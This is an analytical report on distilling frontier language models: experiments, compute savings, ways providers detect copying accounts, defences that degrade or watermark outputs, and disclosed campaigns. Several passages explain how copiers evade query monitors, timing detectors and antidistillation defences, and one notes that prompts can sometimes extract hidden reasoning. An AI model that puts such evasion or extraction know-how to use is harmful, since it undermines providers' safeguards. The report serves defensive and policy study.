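In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. All of this broad training data came from public sources, mainly a website where users shared their chats, so collecting it required no queries to OpenAI's service, and closing a copier's account would not have prevented it.

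Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with definite answers, the students did no better than before, and sometimes did worse. LLaMA 7B's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers seem to have mistaken this tone for accuracy. The students also picked up some of ChatGPT's reluctance to produce toxic text.

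Copying a narrow skill worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on these raised LLaMA 7B's score on the benchmark from 17 to 22 and LLaMA 13B's from 20 to 27. That closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one.

Their explanation was that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning on far less data mostly teaches the model to use what it already knows. They concluded that open developers would gain more from building better pre-trained models than from collecting more imitation data.

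### What changed with reasoning traces

By 2025, developers could also train a student model on reasoning traces (also called chain of thought), the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The student can then learn to imitate the method as well as the result.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million traces with a smaller student. *The Distillation Game* includes an experiment with three commercial teachers, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *PassNet* (2026) used records of Claude doing one specialised task, writing code that speeds up neural networks' calculations. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used a teacher with its reasoning mode switched off.

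| Experiment | Student | Teacher | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT | Public conversations | Natural Questions | 17 | 10 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT | About 6,000 targeted questions and answers | Natural Questions | 17 | 22 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
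| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4 mini | Traces | GSM8K | 0.8 | 54.8 |
| *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Traces | MATH | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| *PassNet* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3,899 task records | Code optimisation | 0.139 | 0.371 |
| Jiang | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | 10,000 answers | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

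AIME is an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH and its 500-question subset have competition problems. The scores are percentages except in *PassNet*, where the frontier models scored about 0.410. The student model in *PassNet* closed roughly 86% of its gap with the frontier models on this one task.

The *s1* result is the most striking for its size. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. It raised the student's score from 8 of the 30 AIME problems to 15, while the teacher solved 18. When Muennighoff and colleagues made the student continue reasoning each time it was about to stop, it solved 17. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training traces ended in a correct answer, so the student seems to have benefited more from how the traces worked through problems than from their answers.

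Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 traces from Gemini, then selected 1,000 hard questions from many subjects. Training on all 59,000 worked only slightly better than training on the selected 1,000, but 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave much worse results. A provider would have had to cap queries at a very low number to prevent this experiment.

With a weaker student, Guha and colleagues found that more data did help. Successive versions of their dataset had about 17,000, 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples, and the students' AIME 2025 scores were 12.7, 25.3, 38.7 and 53.3. They also improved their methods between versions, so the added data explains only part of the gain. One improvement was to ask the teacher the same question up to 16 times, which gave the student more to learn from without requiring new questions.

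The newer experiments don't establish that reasoning traces overturned the 2023 finding, because they also used much better students and mostly tested mathematics instead of factual knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues' student could already solve 84% of MATH-500 before it was trained on any traces. *The Distillation Game* separates these factors a little by training the same student with and without traces. On GSM8K, the student reached only 3.4% with questions and answers alone, against 52% to 55% with traces, but on MATH it reached 11.3% with questions and answers alone, and traces added only one to five points. The student started below 1% on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, probably because it wasn't answering in the expected form, so some of its gain there may come from learning how to set out an answer.

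Jiang happened to use the same student model as Guha and colleagues. Training on Jiang's 10,000 ordinary answers left the student's MATH-500 score unchanged, while training on Guha and colleagues' 1.2 million reasoning traces raised it from 70.8 to 90.0. The two datasets differed in size as well as kind. When Jiang removed the working from the training answers, the student's score fell to 31.4, presumably because it had learned to answer without working the problem out.

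Small differences between such scores mean little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested one distilled model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and got 52.3%, plus or minus 6.3 points. The large gains in *s1* and *OpenThoughts* easily exceed that margin, but the *s1* student solved only two more problems by thinking for longer, a gain of 6.7 points that barely exceeds it.

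### Does the teacher have to be the best model?

Experiments suggest that weaker models often teach as well as the strongest one, which would make withholding the strongest model less effective at slowing copiers. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight Qwen model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests they cared about. In *The Distillation Game*, students taught by the Gemini, Claude and GPT models scored within about three points of one another on GSM8K and within about four on MATH.

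Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that leading open projects have struggled greatly to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers. Lambert writes that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". QwQ-32B is one such teacher, and developers excluded from frontier models can still download it, so access restrictions cannot stop them from using it.

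An important exception is when a developer moves into a field where its own models are weak, because a frontier model can supply the first good examples. Lambert suggests this would be very useful for a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. If a weaker teacher never solves a problem, developers cannot collect correct solutions from it. Withholding the best model should therefore matter most for abilities that no open model has yet, which may include the ones that worry governments most.

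### Four uses of a stronger model

In all the experiments so far, a student model imitates a teacher model's text, but CNAS identifies four other ways a developer can use a stronger model.

A developer can ask the teacher model to write scenarios, tasks and example answers, then use this synthetic data at any stage of training. A developer can also extract the teacher's reasoning traces. American developers now often hide their models' full reasoning, though CNAS notes that carefully written prompts can still sometimes reveal it.

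The third use is data cleaning, in which the teacher removes duplicates, errors and low-quality material from data the developer already has. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, describes most distillation as fairly harmless work of this kind, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. Many models can do it, though one is usually best. The *s1* team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort questions by subject and check which the Qwen models could already solve. The benefit depends on what the developer cleans. Guha and colleagues got better results by choosing questions that a model had rated as difficult, but none of their many methods for checking the teacher's answers helped significantly.

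The fourth use is grading answers during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but a developer needs a very capable grader to judge whether a model has translated an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking any feature. The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which a separate model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student trains until that model can no longer tell them apart.

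Grading's contribution is unclear. Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as graders, because it would cost too much and grading by models is messy. CNAS gives no measurement of the effect, but expects it to differ greatly between a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve and one that takes 10 million.

Losing access would affect the four uses differently. A developer that has already collected traces or synthetic data can keep training on them after the provider closes its accounts. Grading happens during training, so a cut-off partway through a run would force the developer to find another grader. Estimating the effect of a cut-off would therefore require knowing how the copier was using the model, which can't be determined from the total number of queries.

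### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much a developer with about a tenth of a frontier company's computing power gains by training on a stronger model's answers. Its clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained Qwen models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
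|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that the student models needed several times less pre-training compute than other models with similar scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least a hundred times less than models with similar scores on MATH. Epoch AI is cautious about these figures because the saving varies so much between tests. A student model can do well on the kind of problem it practised and remain weak on others.

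Epoch AI uses rougher comparisons for broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

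These results come from a developer distilling its own model, so an outsider may not be able to repeat them. Epoch AI states in a footnote that DeepSeek trained the student models on R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face, *s1* and *OpenThoughts* all describe plain fine-tuning on R1's text. If the latter three are right, the scores are a fair guide to what an outsider could achieve with enough complete traces.

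The data would not cost much. Epoch AI estimates the amount at around 4 billion tokens. Even at the $125 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview's output, an outsider would pay about $500,000.

### Where the gains stop

The base model a student starts from limits how much it can gain from distillation. In the table of R1's students, the smallest got less than 40% of the teacher's AIME score. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data. Actors excluded from frontier models can now download strong base models, so a small group can repeat the *s1* experiment cheaply. But it cannot reach the frontier by distillation without a base model and computing power of roughly frontier scale.

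Gains also fade on tasks unlike those the copier sampled, though they do carry over to new problems of a similar kind. Guha and colleagues set some tests aside until they had settled their method, and the student's score on one of them, a university-run mathematics competition, rose from 2.0 to 42.7. The student did not improve on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. Its score there fell from 12.7 to 10.2, a drop small enough to be chance.

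Models also copy some habits more closely than others. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude using software tools to handle airline and retail customers. The Qwen model's similarity to Claude in how its actions depended on one another rose by 0.27 to 0.99, while two other measures of similarity rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. On another measure, its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had supplied none of the training data, rose almost as much as its similarity to Claude, so some of what looks like copying may be general improvement.

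Developers aiming for the frontier also need reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same mathematics questions, using either distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better in almost every case. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which did better than either method alone. Distillation made the student more likely to find a correct answer at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to give that answer on the first attempt.

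This fits what practitioners describe. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models, says the data mostly gives a model its start before reinforcement learning brings the large gains. Lambert thinks distillation is contributing less over time for the same reason. A result from Guha and colleagues points the other way. Their student model had only supervised fine-tuning but averaged 55.3 across their tests, while three models of similar size trained with reinforcement learning averaged between 51.6 and 53.2. However, the student's teacher was a reasoning model, so the teacher's developer had already done much of the difficult training.

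How much distillation adds to a full-scale Chinese model remains unknown because nobody outside the laboratories can run the experiment that would measure it. CNAS describes that experiment as training one model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The experiment is becoming more expensive, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also become outdated quickly as copiers change their methods.

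Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected whether their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to copy or had spent limited resources on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS sees China's comparatively small industry for buying training data from human experts as another sign of dependence on distillation. But the Zyphra developer suspects that Chinese laboratories prefer distillation because it is much cheaper, and thinks a domestic industry could grow quickly if they needed one.

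Even CNAS's experiment would not quite measure how much a developer is set back by losing access to Claude, because the developer could replace Claude's answers with traces from an open-weight model or solutions written by paid experts. Measuring that setback would require training a third version of the model on the best of these substitutes and comparing it with the version trained on Claude's answers. The nearest existing result is Guha and colleagues' comparison of teachers, in which the weaker model taught better, but both teachers were open-weight and the student had only 7 billion parameters.

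## Experiments on detecting and blunting distillation

A provider that could stop rivals from training on its answers would not need to deny access to prevent copying. Researchers have tried four defences: looking for copying in the provider's logs, hiding the model's reasoning, altering answers so that they make poor training data, and marking text so that the provider can recognise a copy later. Most of the experiments use small models and mathematics problems, so they are better evidence that a defence fails than that it would hold against a large laboratory.

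### Looking for copiers in the logs

CNAS sorts the available signals of distillation into four groups. Prompt signals come from what the customer asks. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes a customer who asks a model to grade other models' answers and explain its whole grading method, because the explanation is good training material. Identity signals include the account's age, payment method and billing address. Network signals show where a request comes from, and behavioural signals include volume, templates repeated across accounts and sudden switches to a newly released model.

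Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes campaigns to particular laboratories mainly through network and account evidence, such as matching IP addresses and request metadata, with some confirmation from other companies. The prompts were unusual in volume, structure and focus, but that alone would not have identified the laboratory behind them.

Often no single company has all four kinds of signal. A developer sees nearly everything that passes through its own API, but when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. If a copier divides its questions among several hosts, each host sees only some of them. Resellers weaken identity signals further by putting their own accounts between the provider and the user.

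In the campaigns simulated in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), accounts behave like casual users at first and begin systematic questioning later, so a check at sign-up would miss them.

A copying campaign is hardest to detect when it is spread over many accounts that share no address, payment card or device. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider could still learn from the questions alone. Khilar planted 50 copying accounts among real users in a public log of chatbot conversations. Together, the planted accounts sent about 1,640 questions a week, and none was unusually busy. The most robust detector summarised the topics of each account's questions as a list of numbers, then looked for a group of accounts that departed from normal use in the same direction. It raised an alarm only if the group stood out more than groups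 of ordinary users had in past weeks.

On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside, this detector caught campaigns based on a published mathematics dataset every week, with false alarms in about 2% of tests. When copiers mixed in ordinary users' questions, it caught them 50% to 96% of the time, depending on the setup. In earlier tests, methods that judged each account separately caught almost nothing.

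Avoiding detection made distillation much less effective for some student models. A small model that could barely do school mathematics gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 easily detected questions, but only 4.4 from the best campaign that escaped every detector. A student model that already had some of the skill learned as much from ordinary-looking questions as from easily detected ones. A rival laboratory probably falls between these two cases, since its base model is strong but it presumably distills Claude or GPT for skills its own models lack.

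The detector also flagged honest work, raising an alarm every week when ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model, as a firm comparing suppliers might. The copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, far more than any real service would have. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. Detection also fell, from 98% to 32% for the most robust method, when the past weeks used to set the threshold already contained campaign traffic.

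Monitors of this kind may be unable to detect services that forward real customers' questions. Khilar did not simulate such a service, but if the forwarded questions follow the same statistical pattern as everyone else's, a monitor that analyzes only questions cannot distinguish them. A regional block that sends honest users to resellers therefore makes copying through those resellers harder to detect.

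### Timing as a second source of evidence

Accounts can give themselves away even if their questions look normal. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which requests arrived and answers finished. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each waits for one answer before sending the next question. At most eight accounts are ever busy, and the number hardly changes. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

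R = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of each account's own variance)

For example, an account that is busy 20% of the time has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of 40 such accounts add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to unrelated people, the variance of the number busy at once is also 6.4, and R is 1. If exactly eight are busy at every moment, that number has no variance, and R is 0.

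Timing works best for finding more members of a group when some are already known. Khilar added artificial groups of accounts to a real service's logs and gave the detector a fifth of each group. Within 20 minutes, it ranked the remaining members of four kinds of group above 94% to 100% of the real accounts, on average. Searches that started without any known members failed to find the artificial group in any of the three hours tested. They did find two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent almost identical numbers of requests, but nobody outside the service can tell whether those accounts were doing anything wrong.

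A company that spreads one job over several of its own accounts looks just like a campaign. Khilar calculates that if honest cases like this outnumber campaigns ten to one, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone will flag honest customers. Copiers who know about the detector can also evade it. Doing so slowed them by roughly 40% when the provider set tight limits on each account and they could run few programs at once, but hardly at all when the limits were loose.

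### False alarms when few accounts distil

Even an accurate detector will mostly accuse honest people if copiers are rare enough. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 500 of them distil, a share of 0.05%. A detector flags 90% of the distillers. If *π* is the share of accounts that distil, *d* the share of distillers that the detector flags and *f* the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake, then

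share of flagged accounts that really distil = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate per honest account | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that really distil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

Khilar cites one provider's report that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per honest account, the provider would be in the middle row or somewhat better, and two out of three bans could still be mistakes.

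A second, independent check can clear most of the honest accounts that the first one flagged. Suppose investigators check payment and network records, and confirm 90% of the distillers but also wrongly confirm 1% of the honest accounts. About 405 distillers and 10 honest accounts remain, so almost 98% of the remaining accounts are distillers. But the errors of two checks are seldom independent. A university group that tests models from many accounts, on one grant and one network, could easily be wrongly flagged by both.

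In their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI tell developers to watch for three signs of distillation: accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. A legitimate start-up that uses a model heavily could show all three. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and the services that route requests between models to compare what they see. That would give investigators the second check that a single company may lack, but it would also reduce customers' privacy somewhat.

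### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can withhold the most useful training material, their models' full reasoning traces, instead of trying to identify who is distilling. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI shows summaries of its reasoning models' traces and that Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. Users still get the full answer along with the summary.

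Javaheri and colleagues tested whether showing summaries instead of full reasoning traces protects a model's reasoning from distillation. They trained one group of student models on a teacher's full traces and another on material derived from its summaries and final answers. Immediately after distillation, the students trained without full traces did worse. After both groups underwent reinforcement learning, the gap on harder mathematics problems essentially disappeared. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison.

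Their explanation is that a summary, like a hint, contains the useful steps of a solution. The student only needs enough help to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, because reinforcement learning can build on those successes. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tasks were all mathematical, so the experiment does not show how much a summary gives away about other work, such as several hours spent on a large program. Summaries also make a copier do more processing and stop models from revealing passwords that appear in their reasoning.

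### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

A more ambitious defence changes the model's text so that a person can still use it but a student model learns poorly from it. The best-known example is *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which points out that fear of distillation gives companies a reason to restrict what users see, so a working defence could let them show more.

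The provider doesn't know what model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy student, as a stand-in. The method then has four steps.

1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates the gradient *g*. This is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters, *θ*, makes it worse at the task fastest.

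2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves that copy's parameters a small distance *δ* in this direction.

3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both proxies give a probability *q* to every candidate token *v*. The difference is an estimate of how much harm the token would do to a student:

   harm(v) = [log q(v; θ + δg) − log q(v; θ)] / δ

4. The teacher adds this harm score to its own preferences before choosing. Its new probability for each token is proportional to

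   exp[ (log p(v)) / T + λ · harm(v) ]

   where *p* is the teacher's normal probability, *T* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength of the defence.

The method works because training a student on a token shifts its parameters to make that token more likely. If the worsened proxy assigns the token a higher probability than the normal proxy does, that shift is partly in the direction that makes a student worse at mathematics. When *λ* is zero, the teacher behaves as usual.

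In a made-up example with the temperature at 1, the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If *λ* · harm is −0.2 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become about 43% and 57%. A nonsensical word that started at 0.01% would stay below 0.02% even with the same boost of 0.5. In principle, the teacher mostly picks among words it might have used anyway, and the damage builds up over thousands of small choices.

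Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that the altered traces were often ungrammatical, contained nonsense or got stuck in repetition. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sometimes switched to another language in the middle of an English problem. It could still reach the right answer, so a test that scores only final answers would miss the harm to anyone who reads the reasoning.

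The defence also made the teacher less accurate. Libon and colleagues looked at settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of GSM8K's school-level problems. Under the original test conditions, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% when it reduced the teacher's by 20%. A company that sells answers would probably not accept that trade-off for all its customers.

### DistillGuard's comparison of simpler defences

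*DistillGuard* compares nine versions of cruder defences under the same conditions. Jiang sorts the defences into three categories: perturbation, which rewords the teacher's answers; poisoning, which replaces some of them with plausible wrong ones; and throttling, which removes the working or cuts answers short. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general instructions, a defence altered the answers, and a student trained on the altered answers.

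Jiang measures each defence in two ways:

distillation effectiveness = (student's score with the defence) / (student's score without it)

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence) / (teacher's score without it)

An ideal defence would score low on both. The table shows the undefended student and four of the nine defences. The last two columns are averages over the three tests.

| Defence | Student's maths (%) | Student's code (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Effectiveness of distillation | Cost to users |
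|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | none |
| Strongest rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |

Only removing the step-by-step working from answers made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Jiang concludes that such defences mostly fail, even against a copier who does not try to get around them. On this account, anything that keeps an answer useful to a customer also keeps it useful for training a student model.

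That may be true, but Jiang's measure makes it hard to tell. It compares the students' final scores rather than their improvement, and Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable. If distillation adds little to the student's skills, the effectiveness figure can stay close to 1 even when a defence blocks most of that gain.

The one apparent success is also hard to interpret. Removing the working cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang says the teacher solves each problem before the defence deletes the working, so its final answers should have been unaffected. Such a large fall suggests that many of them were affected, or that the scoring program could no longer read them. If so, broken training data, rather than the missing steps, may explain some of the student's decline.

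In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) report more success with rewriting. Their method changes the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's answers stay as accurate as before, and they found that it impaired students of up to 32 billion parameters. According to Libon and colleagues, Ding and Cui's team too tested its method only against a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

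### How much the verdict depends on the copier

Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence works requires specifying whom it has to stop. They describe a copier by its query budget *Q* (the number of queries it can send), its data budget *D* (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface profile *P* (what the provider lets users control and what it returns). *Q* and *D* differ because a copier can send the same prompt more than once. Good prompts are expensive to produce, while repeating a query adds only the provider's fee and the risk of detection.

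They then repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 mathematics prompts, changing one condition at a time. Routine clean-up of the collected text, which requires no extra queries, recovered much of the student model's lost performance. When the copier could send at least twice as many queries as it had prompts, the three weakest of the defence's five settings had almost no effect. The other two failed when the copier could send more queries and also supply the opening of the model's answer. Some providers allow users to do this, but Anthropic stopped allowing it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

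A provider might respond by capping queries, but a tight cap is hard to justify because the defence makes some answers wrong and honest users have to ask again. If each attempt were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, an honest user would need about 1.4 attempts per problem on average. A stronger defence therefore makes repeated questions look more like normal use. Libon and colleagues gave the copier the number of queries that an honest user would need, and at the stronger settings its student model recovered almost completely.

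The same framework helps compare altered answers with access denial, which reduces *Q*. Altered answers do more damage when *Q* is small, so denial would make them a more effective defence, unless resellers restore the lost queries.

### What reinforcement learning undoes

Because a serious competitor would keep training after distillation, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a student with 0.5 billion parameters and measured the student after distillation and again after reinforcement learning. They used three strengths of the defence, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

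All three settings hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students taught with the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student taught on normal answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled answers had still helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, which Javaheri and colleagues attribute to the student having had a very bad teacher. They think even the 10% loss would be too much for a company to impose on its customers.

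This result is from a very small model, and this sort of reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check. Spoiled training data might do more lasting harm in fields such as legal drafting, where no program can check the student model's answers, though nobody seems to have tested this. But developers compete hardest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check.

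Refusing to answer is more robust, if the provider can limit refusals to a narrow field. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions foiled a rival's attempt to distil those skills. Such refusals still restrict access, but by subject instead of by person or country. A provider cannot protect general programming ability this way, because customers are paying for it.

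### Altering answers in secret

The US agencies' advisory recommends that developers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this is meant for high-confidence cases and that the provider would not tell the user. Some deception of this kind already happens. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, showed its API silently adding descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions.

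The argument for secrecy is sensible. A copier who loses an account knows at once and can replace it, but one who receives bad answers may keep paying for them. Limiting the changes to suspects also spares nearly all honest customers, 99.9% of them in the illustrative example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The other 1,000 or so would be worse off than if the provider had banned them. A banned customer can appeal or go to a competitor, but one who gets subtly wrong code or calculations without warning may rely on them. Honest evaluation looks so much like distillation that the people affected could well include researchers who test models for safety, and their published results would then describe a model that other users never see. Customers who know that a provider does this would also have reason to wonder whether each odd answer was deliberate.

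The benefit is doubtful too. The agencies say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and the laboratory results suggest that a copier can recover from mild alterations. A provider confident enough to corrupt someone's answers usually has enough evidence to close the account. Secret alteration might make sense during a short investigation of an account that payment or network records already link to a campaign, if a person reviews each case. Used automatically on suspicious prompts, it would mostly harm innocent users.

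### Watermarks and fingerprints as evidence

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. If a student model trained on that text picks up the pattern, this is evidence that it learned from the teacher. Watermarks don't prevent copying, but Jiang considers them more promising than altering answers because they need not reduce quality. *DistillGuard* did not test them.

As a simplified example of the evidence a watermark provides, suppose the provider secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each position in a text, and its model slightly favours one half. Unrelated text should use favoured tokens about 50% of the time. If a suspect model writes 10,000 tokens and 52% of them are favoured, that is 200 more than expected. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the excess is four standard deviations. If the tokens are independent, chance alone would produce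 an excess at least this large about once in 30,000 tests. A provider that tested 100 innocent models at this threshold would have about a 0.3% chance of accusing any of them.

In a dispute, this would be good evidence that the teacher's text had reached the suspect model's training data. If the suspect model's weights are open, anyone could generate fresh text and repeat the test, although the provider would have to show that it chose its secret pattern before seeing the model's output. Similarity without a planted pattern is much weaker evidence. In the earlier experiment with customer-service records, training a student on Claude's behaviour also made it resemble DeepSeek R1, which had supplied none of the data.

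A fingerprint would not show how the suspect's model picked up the pattern or how much the suspect gained from the teacher. The model could have trained on chatbot conversations that people had published, and the 2023 imitation experiments used large public collections of these. It could also have learned from another company's model that had learned from the teacher. Proving a breach of terms would require account records that connect the suspect to the questions, and if the suspect bought access through a reseller, those records may identify only the reseller.

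A missing fingerprint also proves little. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing text often removes its subtle patterns. A developer that uses a stronger model only to grade answers or remove bad data may never train on that model's text, and so would leave no pattern to find.

Fingerprints could still help with the problem IAPS identified, that copiers expect no serious penalty. With a clear match and good account records, a provider could keep its service open and pursue the copier afterwards, in court or through government sanctions. That threat means little to a company with no American business. To prevent such companies from copying, a provider can only limit how many answers they collect.

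## Distillation campaigns that companies and agencies have disclosed

Since 2024, US companies and agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. There is little doubt that it happens. Even Toner, who thinks distillation's importance is unclear, told the Senate in April 2026 that the evidence for it was strong. It is much harder to tell how much the copiers gained, or whether they would have behaved differently with lawful access. Nearly all the published numbers come from Anthropic and cover only what it detected.

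### Early suspicions about DeepSeek

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser, then said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither claim included a count of accounts or exchanges.

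These suspicions predate Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule, so that rule cannot have started the copying. But they don't show what DeepSeek would have done as an ordinary customer, because OpenAI did not offer its products in China either.

### The disclosures of February 2026

In the same month, three American developers, including OpenAI and Google, disclosed attempts to distill their models. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had used third-party services to hide the source of their requests. Google's threat-intelligence group described similar attempts on Gemini and said they had increased over the previous year.

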